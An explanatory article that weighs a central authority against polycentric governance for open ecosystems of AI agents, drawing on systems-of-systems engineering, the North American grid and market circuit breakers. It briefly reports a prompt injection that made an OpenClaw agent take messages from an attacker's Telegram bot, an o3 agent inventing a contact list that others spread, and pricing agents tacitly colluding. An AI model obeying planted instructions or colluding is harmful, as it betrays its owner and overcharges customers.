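# Central authority or polycentric governance for open ecosystems of AI agents

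## Open agent ecosystems and the problem of assuring the whole

In an open agent ecosystem, AI agents belonging to many independent owners interact, and nobody controls who takes part. The agents may place orders, negotiate prices, answer customers or call on software tools that strangers wrote. Each owner can test and monitor its own agents, but some failures arise only when agents interact, and there is no settled answer to who should guard against those. One option is a designated authority, such as a regulator, a platform or a registry (a service that records agents or tools and lets others look them up and check claims about them). The alternative is several overlapping bodies, like those the political economists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom studied.

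### Agents, owners and openness

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that makes it work in a loop: it plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. For Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, the loop is what separates an agent from a model that answers a single prompt. A chess engine also runs in a loop, but all it can do is play chess. An agent with a web browser and a payment card can attempt so many different things that nobody can list them in advance and check them one by one. (Words such as "plans" and "negotiates" describe patterns in what these systems do, and imply nothing about understanding or intent.)

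An agent's owner is the organisation or person that deploys it and is responsible for it. A bank that runs fifty agents in its back office is the only owner there, and it decides which agents take part. Once the bank puts one of them on a public website, where anyone's agent may call it, the bank no longer decides which agents take part, and the setting is open.

Few firms have deliberately gone far in this direction. Reid and colleagues talked to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that two kinds of agent were common as of mid-2026: agents that help staff, whose output a person or a program can check, and narrow customer-facing agents behind strict guardrails. Agents designed to coordinate with one another were rare. Openness tends to come from customers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, lets individuals send an agent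 to check in for a flight or deal with a company's service desk without a compliance department's approval. In the same month, Mastercard began to let some Australian bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases. Large open ecosystems are therefore mostly still to come, and much of the evidence about them comes from simulations, small experiments and older systems that resemble them.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably. The evidence may come from tests, audits, red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker) or a record of past operation. The usual method is to check the parts, assemble them, and then check the result. In an open ecosystem, nobody assembles the parts. The system forms when separate owners happen to deploy agents that can reach one another, and no owner ever has the whole system available to test.

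### An order that fails without an alarm

Suppose that in February 2026 a café chain's agent orders coffee from a roaster's agent. They exchange a structured record, which engineers recommend because free text is easier to misread. The record lists the item as coffee, the quantity as 18 and the deadline as 03-07-2026. The chain counts in bags and writes the month first, so its agent has ordered eighteen bags for 7 March. The roaster counts in crates and writes the day first, so its agent has accepted an order for eighteen crates on 3 July. The two readings come from an illustration by Reid and colleagues, who also note that the label "deadline" can have different operational meanings for each side.

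Both agents had passed their tests. The chain had asked its agent for eighteen bags by 7 March and checked that the record matched what its own staff would write. The roaster had given its agent sample orders and checked that the right crates went out on the right day. An automatic check on the exchange would not have caught the problem, since 03-07-2026 is a valid date under both conventions and 18 is a valid number. On 7 March no coffee arrives, and the roaster's system shows the order as on schedule for 3 July. No alarm goes off, because neither agent has done anything its owner would count as an error. When the two firms dispute the order, each can produce a log in which its own agent acted correctly.

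This is an interaction failure, a harm that agents produce by acting together although each behaves as its owner designed it. The fault lies in the pairing, so more testing of either agent alone would not have found it. The problem is older than language models. Kopetz (2013), in *System-of-Systems Complexity*, observed that when two organisations design the systems on either side of a message interface, they will normally specify the meaning of the messages differently. Language models add to the problem because an agent may fill the gap in an incomplete order with a plausible guess and carry on, where a conventional program might reject the order.

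Nobody knows how common such failures are between firms. Reid and colleagues cite one empirical study that attributed roughly a third of multi-agent system failures to miscoordination between agents. They add that real-world incident data are scarce because companies discover most failures internally and have reputational reasons not to disclose them.

Not all trouble among several agents fits the definition. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and four agents then spent four days looking for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Unlike the coffee order, this episode began with one agent's plain mistake, which the others spread, so a more reliable o3 would have prevented it.

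This case is easy to repair, however, because both firms lose by it and so have a reason to agree on a date format and run a trial order. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and the coffee order is a case of miscoordination. Collusion is harder to repair because the agents' owners gain from it. Several sellers may each tell a pricing agent to maximise its own margin. Each agent finds that rivals match every price cut and often follow a rise, and prices settle well above the competitive level without the agents ever exchanging a message. Customers pay the higher prices, but they are not party to any contract that could correct the problem. Other failures involve too many participants for a contract between two firms to help. If thousands of shoppers' agents respond to one energy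 retailer's discount, they may all switch at once, push up that retailer's price, and then all switch again. A scheme that works for date formats may do nothing about collusion or mass switching.

### What an owner loses from tier to tier

How much an owner can do about such failures depends on where its agents operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

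Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It can set all the permissions, keep a complete log, run the entire system in a sandbox, undo actions and switch everything off. It knows each agent directly and can base its trust on that knowledge. It tends to run short of attention, since agents can act faster than its staff can review their actions.

Federated governance begins when several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. An owner can no longer inspect every agent involved or test the combined system by itself. Its logs stop at the boundary, and joining them to the other firm's records takes shared infrastructure. Once its agent has committed to a purchase or sent data across the boundary, the owner cannot reverse this without the other side's cooperation or a legal process. In return, it can rely on a framework that may define terms,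 require joint tests, allow a cooling-off period and name an arbitrator. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a shared framework. If the café chain and the roaster had met in such a marketplace, its operator could have required one date format and one unit for coffee.

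In an open environment the owner also loses the framework, and no mediator vouches for the other party. The owner may be unable to find out who is behind the other agent, or whether it is an AI agent at all, in which case there may be nobody to hold to a contract. Reid and colleagues advise owners to treat every counterparty as untrusted. Beyond that, they think an owner can either confine its agent to tasks so narrow that little can go wrong, or adopt voluntary standards that depend on public infrastructure, much of which does not yet exist.

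An owner picks its tier by deciding where to deploy, but the tier can change without the owner noticing. A company may build a service desk for human customers and believe it governs every agent involved. If a customer then sends their own agent, the company governs only part of the system. An attacker can cause the same change. Zenity Labs, a security research group, showed that a planted instruction could make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection over Telegram and take messages from a bot the attacker controlled.

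The tiers describe agents from the viewpoint of an organisation that deploys them, and Reid and colleagues leave dealings between two consumers' agents out of their analysis. The tiers show clearly what an owner can no longer do, but they are less precise about who, if anyone, has authority over the whole. Systems engineers have an older and more precise vocabulary for that question.

### Four degrees of authority over the whole

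Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, reserved the term "system of systems" for assemblies whose parts can do useful work when separated (operational independence) and are acquired and run by separate parties at least partly for their own purposes (managerial independence). Size and distance do not matter. An air defence network on a single ship can qualify, but a single missile does not, however complicated it is.

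Maier then sorted these systems by the kind of control a manager has over them. In a directed system, a central manager runs the whole for a specific purpose, and the parts are normally subordinate to it, as in most integrated air defence networks. A collaborative system also has a central body, but it cannot compel anyone. His example is the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force works out standards but cannot enforce them. The only enforcement comes from large service providers that refuse to carry the traffic of those who misbehave. A virtual system has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Maier's examples are the World Wide Web and national economies.

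American defence engineers later found that many of their programmes fell between directed and collaborative, and called these acknowledged systems. An acknowledged system has recognised objectives, a designated manager and its own resources, while its parts keep their separate owners, budgets and development plans. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) stress that the manager does not control all the parts and may not even be aware of every system that affects its objectives. An international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Taxonomy of systems of systems* (2019), has since adopted all four types.

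The type affects how people can design and check the whole. *Architecting Systems of Systems with Different Levels of Centralized Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, analyzes two examples. A wildfire force is directed, so its planners can derive what each aircraft must do from the goal of putting out fires. A network of air taxis and landing sites in a city is collaborative. No company can design the whole network, so each designs its own part, and the only requirements that apply to the whole network are those the companies have agreed on, above all for interfaces.

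A company's internal agents form a directed system, if they form a system of systems at all. By Maier's test, agents that one owner acquires and runs for a single purpose are just one large system. They start to qualify as a system of systems only when departments run agents for their own purposes. A marketplace is an acknowledged system. Its operator publishes its objectives and can suspend sellers who break the terms, but the sellers own and design their agents, and the operator cannot see inside them. The open web is a virtual system, as Maier classified it in 1998.

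That leaves the collaborative type for partnerships in which firms write their own rules and no operator has authority over them. Reid and colleagues put such partnerships in the same federated tier as marketplaces, though they note that a framework can come either from the participants or from a single mediating party. This distinction matters more than any other in the tier for choosing between a central authority and several overlapping ones, because an acknowledged system has a designated manager, while nobody in a collaborative system can compel the rest.

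Maier thought that much of the trouble in large systems came from people mistaking one type for another. Builders who take a collaborative system for a directed one expect the operators of its parts to act against their own interest on request, which they are unlikely to do. Kopetz likewise argues that nobody can force systems belonging to other organisations to serve the common goal, and that one can only influence them with incentives. Maier's example of a system between types is the International Space Station. NASA had considerable authority over its purposes and specifications, but one Russian component kept the whole assembly in orbit, and the project had limited influence over whether the Russian space agency would deliver that component on time, or at all. A safety plan that relies on somebody to suspend a misbehaving AI agent is reasonable in a marketplace, but it could be the equivalent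 mistake on the open web, where there may be nobody able to do so.

Sommerville notes in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* that Maier considers collaboration important in all the types on this scale, and finds it unclear how Maier derives his classes from that. Real settings don't always fit one class. A seller's agent may trade inside a marketplace and later collect prices from the open web. Authority can also vary by task within a single system. On the internet, nobody can order a network to adopt a standard, but a few large providers can cut it off. It is therefore more useful to ask who has authority over a particular task than who is in charge of an ecosystem.

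### Six jobs, and who might do them

Two recent documents help define the jobs. Reid and colleagues examine four governance practices that become harder when agents interact: attribution (tracing an outcome to the agents and people that caused it), authorisation (making sure each agent acts with a mandate), oversight and evaluation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published on 2 September 2026, presents a memo that grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution in Paris. It sets out five areas for action: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise.

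The six assurance functions in the table below draw on both lists, but the grouping is this reference's own. Authorisation has no separate row because an owner can mostly do it alone, by deciding what its agent may do. Incident reporting comes under monitoring. Halting has its own row because the people who can monitor agents are often not the people who can stop them. Changing the rules has no separate heading in either list, but it is included here because agents and their surroundings change quickly, and a test or standard that fits today's agents may be out of date in six months.

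| Assurance function | In the coffee order | Nearest governance practice | Nearest area for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify agents and owners | Establish which firm answers for the roaster's agent | Identity management, which underlies all four | Identify |
| Test them together | Run a trial order between the two agents | Evaluation | Evaluate |
| Monitor the population | Notice that many buyers' orders are going astray in the same way | Oversight | Monitor, report |
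| Halt | Suspend automatic orders until someone finds the cause | Oversight, authorisation | Monitor (automated containment) |
| Assign responsibility | Decide who pays for the missing coffee | Attribution | Incentivise (liability, insurance) |
| Change the rules | Fix one meaning of "deadline" for everyone | None | None |

Some of these go beyond testing and audit, which is what people usually mean by assurance. But confidence that an ecosystem will behave acceptably depends partly on what happens when it does not. A population of agents warrants more confidence if someone can stop it and fix the rules it operates under.

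A central integrator is a designated body with the authority to perform these functions for the whole ecosystem. In polycentric governance, several formally independent decision centres perform them for overlapping parts of the ecosystem under some shared rules. One arrangement need not suit all six. The Cooperative AI Foundation planned a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, partly on which actors are best placed to carry out each of its five actions, and the same question applies to each of these six functions.

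A state could keep one register of agents and their owners, as many do for companies, or platforms and payment networks could each vouch for the agents they deal with and recognise one another's records. Rival firms would also have to bring their agents to a shared place for joint testing, and it is not obvious whether they would sooner trust a public laboratory, an industry body or a commercial tester. Joint testing also needs funding because, as Reid and colleagues note, the possible states of a multi-agent system multiply with the number of agents, and runs from the same starting point can end differently, so testers must repeat them many times.

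Who can see enough to monitor the whole ecosystem? A marketplace operator sees only its own marketplace. A regulator might see several if the law entitled it to the data, and owners might pool what they know if they trusted whoever held the pool. The companies that host agents, supply their models and process their payments each already have some power to halt them. Could any of these companies stop a failure that has spread to the others' customers, or does that take a body with authority over all of them? Courts might assign responsibility, as might arbitrators whom the parties name in advance, or insurers might put a price on it. Who should be able to change the rules: a legislature, a standards committee, the platform with the most users, or the owners themselves by agreement?

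## The argument that the whole needs a designated authority

People who ask for a central authority over AI agents may have quite different bodies in mind. A body counts as a central integrator only if it can get the information a function requires, even from unwilling owners, and has some leverage over owners who ignore its decisions. Both powers must cover everyone whose agents take part, because otherwise the failure can happen among the agents left out.

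### A regulator, a platform or a registry

A regulator has the legal power to demand an owner's logs, fine the owner or order the agent's withdrawal without the owner's consent. But it can do this only within its jurisdiction, and only to owners it can find. If an agent runs on a rented server abroad for an anonymous owner, the regulator needs another country's help.

A platform can expel an agent from its own market. It can observe the traffic there directly and act within seconds, under terms that every seller accepted on joining. But the expelled agent can continue operating in another market, which the platform can't observe or control.

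A registry can list an agent or remove it, but removal changes very little if nobody checks the list. If marketplaces and payment companies refuse to deal with unlisted agents, removal comes close to shutting the agent down.

Suppose a foundation gives every agent a unique name and records which owner answers for it, but cannot stop any of them. The foundation is a central integrator for identification, provided that it checks what owners tell it and can refuse a false claim, but it is not one for halting agents. Calling it "the central authority" would invite the mistake Maier warned about, since people would assume that somebody can stop a misbehaving agent.

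The foundation can also gain power without doing anything. If the largest marketplaces start turning away agents that lack one of its names, then withdrawing a name shuts an agent out of most trade. The foundation can then halt agents, even though nobody decided to give it that power and it probably has no procedure for using it fairly. A good way to find out what a naming body controls is to ask what an agent can still do after losing its name.

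### Four premises and what can be said against them

The argument for a central integrator runs like this:

1. Some failures belong to the combination of agents and not to any one of them.
2. No owner has the view, the power and the incentive to deal with those failures.
3. Voluntary agreement will not fill the gap, because some owners will free-ride and others will not join.
4. A designated body could fill it.

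Engineers rarely dispute that a system can fail even when its parts are sound. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, call it common knowledge that a group of safe systems is not automatically safe. Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo (2024), in *Looking back and forward*, overstate the difficulty of predicting how a group will behave. They imagine drones from different city councils flying together to watch for floods, and claim that an observer who knew how each drone behaves still could not deduce that the drones will flock. But someone who knows the rules each member follows can find out what the group will do by simulating them together. In 1987, Craig Reynolds produced convincing flocks on a computer from three rules that each simulated bird followed.

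A sceptic might object that if the failure follows from how the agents are built, the solution is just to build better agents. For example, if the café chain's agent had written the month as a word, the coffee would have arrived.

This has two problems. Running the rules together requires having them all in one place, and nobody in an open ecosystem has them all. Many repairs also work only if everybody makes the same one. For example, writing the day first is no better or worse than writing the month first, but an owner that switches on its own may cause the mix-up it hoped to prevent. The premise therefore holds in a modest form. One can in principle trace the failure to the agents, but nobody will find it by working on one agent alone, and often nobody can fix it that way either.

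In *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems*, Honour (2013) explains that each component has an owner who tests it. Proving that the whole system works is outside that owner's job, and it may not be anyone else's job either.

A large enough owner does have a strong reason to prevent miscoordination, because it loses along with everyone else. A company whose agents make up 60 per cent of a market's traffic sees most of what happens there, suffers much of the damage and can change its own agents quickly. The same incentive does not extend to collusion, where the biggest seller may gain the most from high prices.

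A better objection is that no single organization needs to have the ability to see a problem, the power to stop it and the incentive to do so. A payment company might notice that something is wrong, a hosting company might be able to stop it, and an insurer might have the strongest reason to want it stopped. The second premise doesn't rule this out. But these companies would have to agree to act together, so the argument then depends heavily on its claims about voluntary agreement.

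An owner can gain by free-riding on shared monitoring even when every owner would be better off if all of them paid. Suppose that 100 owners could each pay 10 towards monitoring, and that each payment prevents harm worth 30, spread evenly over all of them. An owner gets back 0.30 from its own payment, so it loses 9.70 by paying, whatever the others do. Yet if all of them pay, each gets 30 for its 10. In general, a contribution that costs *c* and yields a benefit *b* spread evenly over *n* owners is worthwhile for the group when *b* is greater than *c*, but for the contributing owner only when *b*/*n* is greater than *c*. The gap between these two conditions widens as the number of owners grows.

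Partial membership would remain a problem even if every member paid in full. An agreement binds only the owners that sign it, and an owner that profits from a failure has little reason to sign. The agents of owners that don't sign still deal with the members' agents.

However, groups of users have often governed themselves, as Elinor Ostrom documented. The arithmetic above assumes that owners choose only once and that nobody can punish a shirker. Owners that deal with one another every day can refuse to trade with a firm that does not pay. But they must know who the firm is and be able to keep it out, and an open ecosystem guarantees neither. The premise is therefore convincing for a large, shifting and partly anonymous population, but doubtful for forty firms in one marketplace.

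The remaining claim is that a designated body could do the job. Kaplan's study of American defence programmes, *A New Conceptual Framework for Net-Centric, Enterprise-Wide, System-of-Systems Engineering* (2006), argues that an engineer responsible for a system of systems must work for someone with real authority over it, preferably over its money or its requirements. Otherwise the engineer's recommendations will be "without force". But Kaplan also thought that top-down direction could not solve the underlying problems, which are that the people who build the separate parts lack a shared purpose and struggle to learn what the others are doing.

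The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme is a warning about central authority. According to Honour, it tried to pass firm requirements down from the top through the largest procurement the Defense Department had ever run. The army's needs changed too fast for the programme's managers to keep up. After six years, the planned date of first deployment had slipped by seven years, and the department cancelled the programme. Honour contrasts it with a multinational effort to pool data from earth observation systems. A twelve-member consortium guided that effort, left each system to its own charter, and was still making progress a decade later.

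A defender of central authority can answer that Future Combat Systems tried to design everything, whereas an integrator for AI agents would only have to do a few things, such as halting trade or setting a date format. This seems right, but it supports only the weaker premise that a designated body could plausibly perform some of the six functions. It leaves open whether the body could perform all of them, whether it would act in time, and whose interests it would serve.

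Even if all four premises hold, they do not show that one body should perform every function. Each function may need a body that covers the whole ecosystem, but different functions could have different bodies, just as every pupil in a class has a mother but they don't all have the same one.

Some functions seem to need a central authority more than others. If two issuers can give the same name to different agents, the name no longer identifies one agent, and a halt in one market may send the agents to another. Testing seems to need a central authority less, because several laboratories can test the same combination of agents, and a second may find what the first missed. There are also reasons to separate functions, such as preventing the body that writes a rule from judging whether it applied the rule correctly.

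### The electricity grid before and after 2005

North American electricity companies have tried both voluntary coordination and a designated authority. Their lines and power stations form one system with many owners, so a fault in one company's area can reach its neighbours within seconds. After a blackout in the Northeast in 1965, the companies organised themselves into regional reliability councils. In 1968, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC (2006), the councils formed the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

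NERC wrote standards but could not enforce them. It relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Its $13 million annual budget came from dues that the companies paid to the regional councils, so it depended on the industry it was supposed to oversee.

FirstEnergy, which ran part of the grid in northern Ohio, was to blame for much of what went wrong in the blackout of 14 August 2003. The company had not studied how fragile the Cleveland-Akron area was and had let trees grow too close to its lines. Its monitoring computers failed that afternoon, and its operators did not realise how bad conditions had become. Between 15:05 and 15:57 the trees put three of its main lines out of service. Another major line disconnected just before 16:06, and about six minutes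 later parts of the northeastern grid had broken up into separate islands. The blackout affected some 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost run from $4 billion to $10 billion.

Only the last few minutes look much like an interaction failure. Automatic relays disconnected lines and generators to protect them, largely as their owners had intended, and each disconnection put more strain on what was left. The hours before that are better evidence about the other premises. FirstEnergy's area did have a designated coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 such areas. But MISO's monitoring system lacked live data from a line in a neighbouring area, which kept MISO from seeing FirstEnergy's trouble sooner. FirstEnergy had also not signed MISO's agreement with transmission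 owners, so MISO did not have the authority over it that NERC policy required, though the Task Force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway. MISO and PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, had no joint procedure for a problem near their common boundary.

The Task Force concluded that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted the start of this blackout". It first recommended making the standards mandatory, with penalties. Its second recommendation was to fund NERC and the councils through a surcharge on transmission rates, so they would no longer depend on the companies they oversaw. It also found that several causes were strikingly similar to those of earlier blackouts. Experts had written recommendations after each one, but the industry had not done enough to carry them out.

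That supports the premise about voluntary agreement, with some qualifications. Many western companies had written reliability standards into their wholesale power contracts, and in the Northeast companies that broke the rules faced growing scrutiny from their peers and the public. The Task Force found that both methods had helped. It also blamed the weakness of voluntary compliance partly on recent changes in the industry that had altered everyone's incentives. A voluntary scheme that works among companies with their own territories may stop working once those companies compete.

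In August 2005, Congress enacted a provision (U.S. Code, 2014) that requires all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system to comply with reliability standards and allows FERC to certify one organisation to develop and enforce them. NERC was the only applicant, and FERC certified it in *Order Certifying North American Electric Reliability Corporation as the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006). FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) then approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed.

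The result is less centralised than it sounds. The table sorts the work by the six assurance functions. It draws on the certification order, the task force's account of grid operations and the testimony NERC's chief executive gave to Congress (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*).

| Assurance function | Who performs it on the American grid |
|---|---|
| Identify agents and owners | NERC keeps a registry of the companies that must comply |
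| Test them together | Operators and planners study whether the system would survive the loss of its most important line or generator |
| Monitor the population | Regional coordinators watch their own areas, and NERC watches all twelve of the American ones |
| Halt | Grid operators cut off customers to save the rest of the system |
| Assign responsibility | Regional bodies investigate and penalise, with appeals to NERC and then to FERC |
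| Change the rules | Industry groups draft standards and vote on them, NERC's board approves them, and FERC makes them binding |

NERC has a part in most of these functions but performs few of them alone. It does not run the grid, and FERC can send back its standards. The legal duty to comply is the central element. It applies to every company on the bulk-power system, whether or not the company has joined anything, and so removes the partial membership that let FirstEnergy stay outside MISO's agreement.

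The 2005 Act did not prevent the power failure in Texas in February 2021, although it applies to the state's largely separate grid. During a long freeze, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states broke down, lost output or failed to start, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). To avoid a total collapse, operators cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate cut in American history. In Texas alone, over 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to the federal inquiry quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021).

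The danger was well known. After a similar freeze in Texas in 2011, an inquiry had recommended better protection against cold. Those findings became voluntary recommendations for plant owners, as the trade publication Utility Dive reported, and FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said in 2021 that they "were not acted on". In the 2021 freeze, 81 per cent of the generating unit outages happened at temperatures above the ones that the owners had stated their plants could withstand. A binding standard on extreme cold for generators came only with FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023), twelve years after the first freeze, and FERC told NERC to revise it in the same order. The revised version took effect in FERC's rules on 1 October 2025. For most of those twelve years a designated authority with power to enforce standards existed, and it had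 no adequate standard on this subject to enforce. (The industry's vote on its own rules is one possible reason, and one possible route to capture.)

Texas also had something much closer to a true interaction failure than Ohio did. Many power stations there burn natural gas, and many gas wells and processing plants run on electricity. When operators followed their emergency procedures and cut off customers to protect the grid, they also cut off some gas facilities, since most of those that investigators surveyed were not on any list of critical users. Less gas then reached the power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage. FERC attributes 21.5 per cent of the fall in gas production to power cuts, counting both deliberate cuts and storm damage to power lines, so the loop was a contributing cause and not the main one. NERC's authority covers the power system but not the gas wells,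 so none of its reliability standards could have obliged gas producers to prepare.

More recent winters have gone better. The bulk-power system got through Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 without deliberate power cuts, and FERC and NERC partly credited the new cold-weather standards and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. Robb told Congress that the storm was milder than forecast and that closed schools and businesses had reduced demand. These other factors make it hard to say how much the standards contributed. About a million people still lost power because ice brought down local lines, which are outside NERC's remit under the definition in the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* section.

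NERC also can do little about the problem it now considers central, that demand is growing faster than supply. It finds that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses face trouble over the next decade, but it can only urge Congress, regulators and companies to build more. Existing plants are becoming less reliable too. Utility Dive reports from NERC's figures that breakdowns took out 9.2 per cent of conventional generating capacity in 2025, a rate that had rarely passed 8 per cent before.

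The grid is a good precedent for binding everyone to the same rules, but a weaker one for expecting a central body to write good rules quickly. The comparison also makes any plan for AI agents look easier than it would be, because a power company has wires and turbines in known places and cannot join the grid in secret, while an agent's owner can move it to another country's servers in an afternoon.

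### A halt that needs no diagnosis

Stock markets have centralised little more than the decision to halt trading. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading pauses for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is late in the afternoon. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. All the exchanges stop together, because sellers would otherwise move to whichever one stayed open. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020.

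The halt can begin before anyone has worked out who caused the fall. That would be useful with AI agents, where finding the cause of a failure may take weeks. Each exchange stops its own trading, so the halt does not need a single operator either. The exchanges all use the same trigger, and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules.

But the trigger can make things worse. China introduced a similar system in January 2016 with a first threshold of 5 per cent, and many observers thought that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The authorities suspended the system within a week. A trigger can also fail to activate during a crash. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, some American shares briefly traded at a cent, but the market as a whole did not fall far enough to set off the circuit breakers then in force. Prices began to recover just after a Chicago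 exchange, acting under its own rules, paused trading in a single futures contract for five seconds.

AI agents would be harder to stop cleanly than share trading. When an exchange pauses trading, everyone keeps what they already held, but an agent that stops halfway through booking a trip may have paid for the flight and not the hotel.

### Smaller and shorter-lived integrators

Two groups of engineers have proposed having an integrator without putting it in charge of everything. One group would limit it to the services that most others depend on, and the other would appoint it only for the length of a particular job.

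Autran, Auzelle and colleagues (2008), in *Coupling component systems towards systems of systems*, use the example of a forest fire. Nine systems belonging to several owners fight it, including a mobile headquarters, a weather team, ground crews and water bombers. The engineers draw a grid with the nine systems along the diagonal. Whatever one system sends to another goes in the cell where the sender's row meets the receiver's column. The mobile headquarters receives information from six of the other eight systems, while none of them sends anything to the weather team.

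The grid shows where independent upgrades are dangerous. A fire brigade may put off replacing its radios for lack of money while the headquarters moves to a new system, and the two can then no longer communicate, although neither system has broken down. Autran and colleagues suggest reordering the rows and columns so that tightly connected systems sit together, and making a contractor responsible for integrating each cluster. They recommend naming integrators in advance for the most connected services. Elsewhere, owners would rely on contracts or simply take care.

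For AI agents, the likely candidates would be an identity service or a payment protocol that thousands of agents use. If its operator changed the meaning of one field, all of those agents could fail at once, so it makes sense for somebody to be responsible for testing the change with them first. Autran and colleagues themselves object that such an integrator is "an obvious barrier to spontaneous emergence of new behaviors". Unplanned uses are much of the attraction of an open ecosystem.

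The method can also miss problems because it focuses on places where systems exchange a lot. Pricing agents can settle on high prices without exchanging messages, so their cells in the grid would be empty. Somebody would also have to draw the grid, which is manageable for nine systems at a fire but much harder for a population of agents that changes by the hour.

Schneider and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering propose that when machines of different makes cooperate, one system should organise the cooperation and be responsible for the safety of all of it. The role lasts only as long as the job, so a car might lead a convoy in the morning and follow in another car's convoy in the afternoon.

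The lead system needs information about what the others can guarantee, so the group developed conditional safety certificates. Unlike an ordinary certificate, which states that a product is safe, a conditional one states what the product guarantees if certain demands are met. It can list several sets of demands, each with its own guarantee, with weaker guarantees for poorer conditions. Safety experts or an authorised body check the reasoning by hand before issuing the certificate. While running, the machines use simple true-or-false logic to check whether the conditions are met.

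Consider a tractor that pulls a baler, a machine that gathers cut hay into bales. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, and it may come from a different manufacturer. Suppose the industry has agreed that the maker of the baling application is responsible for the whole cooperation. Its engineers list what could go wrong, such as the tractor accelerating when it should not. They handle causes inside the baler in the usual way and turn causes outside it into requirements for the tractor and any extra sensors. When a farmer connects the machines, each one determines which of its guarantees currently hold and sends the result up to the baling application. If the tractor can offer only a weaker guarantee, the application might lower the maximum speed instead of blocking operation.

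The coffee order could work the same way. The café chain's agent starts the transaction, so it takes the lead and its owner is responsible for the result. It requires a guarantee that the roaster's agent reads dates and quantities in a stated format. If the roaster's agent has a certificate for this, the order goes through. If not, the café's agent might order a single bag or refer the order to a person.

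This arrangement needs no permanent authority over the transaction, but it depends on permanent bodies to define the format, check and issue the certificates, and get the industry to accept that whoever leads is responsible. These functions are also central, though much narrower than running the ecosystem.

Language models make the certificates harder to write. Schneider and colleagues note that engineers still cannot get strong evidence that a machine-learning component will always work as intended, and they advise making other, simpler parts of the system responsible for safety. For the roaster, that could be an ordinary program that rejects any order without a unit. It is much less clear what simple part could guarantee that an agent will negotiate honestly.

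The larger gap is that many failures arise from transactions that have no leader in common. When thousands of shoppers' agents switch energy retailer on the same evening, each switch is a separate transaction with its own leader, and each may be safe on its own.

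## What polycentric governance means and when it has worked

The case for one authority over AI agents resembles an older argument about cities. In the 1950s, many American reformers thought metropolitan areas had too many governments. Towns, water agencies and police forces overlapped, which critics called "organized chaos". They wanted to merge them into one large government, an ideal nicknamed Gargantua.

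Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that such an area might work better than it looked. They called it polycentric, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". The centres might compete, sign contracts, cooperate, or turn to a central body to settle disputes. If they took account of one another in these ways, their behaviour could be regular enough to count as a system. Finding out whether they did so meant studying each area.

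The reformers' main complaint was waste. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, answered that two agencies with overlapping territories may be doing different work, as the FBI and a local police force often do. He expected polycentric arrangements to be efficient only if each unit is about as large as the effects of the service it provides, if units cooperate where each would gain, and if they have some way to settle conflicts. A marketplace is large enough to set a date format for its own sellers' agents, but too small to deal with thousands of shoppers' agents that switch energy retailers on the same evening, because the effects reach people who have never used that marketplace.

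### Decentralisation, fragmentation, federalism and markets

A decentralised organisation has only one independent decision centre, which delegates some of its decisions. If a platform lets its regional offices approve new agents, head office can still overrule them or take that power back.

Fragmentation is harder to tell apart from polycentric governance, because both involve several authorities with overlapping responsibilities. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, calls a system polycentric only if its authorities also adjust to one another and keep finding new ways to act together. Three marketplaces that each expel fraudulent agents but never tell each other whom they expelled are merely fragmented.

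*The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges* (Thiel, 2017) reports that some researchers include effective coordination among the centres in the definition of polycentric governance, while many others would leave it out. Leaving it out seems wiser, because otherwise the claim that polycentric systems coordinate well would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about AI agents.

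Not every federal state is polycentric. McGinnis considers a system fragmented but not fully polycentric if every town sits inside one state, every state sits inside one nation, and the national government has the final say on everything. Vincent Ostrom regarded the United States as largely polycentric because its courts, legislatures and states can each block the others, and a citizen who loses before one can often turn to another.

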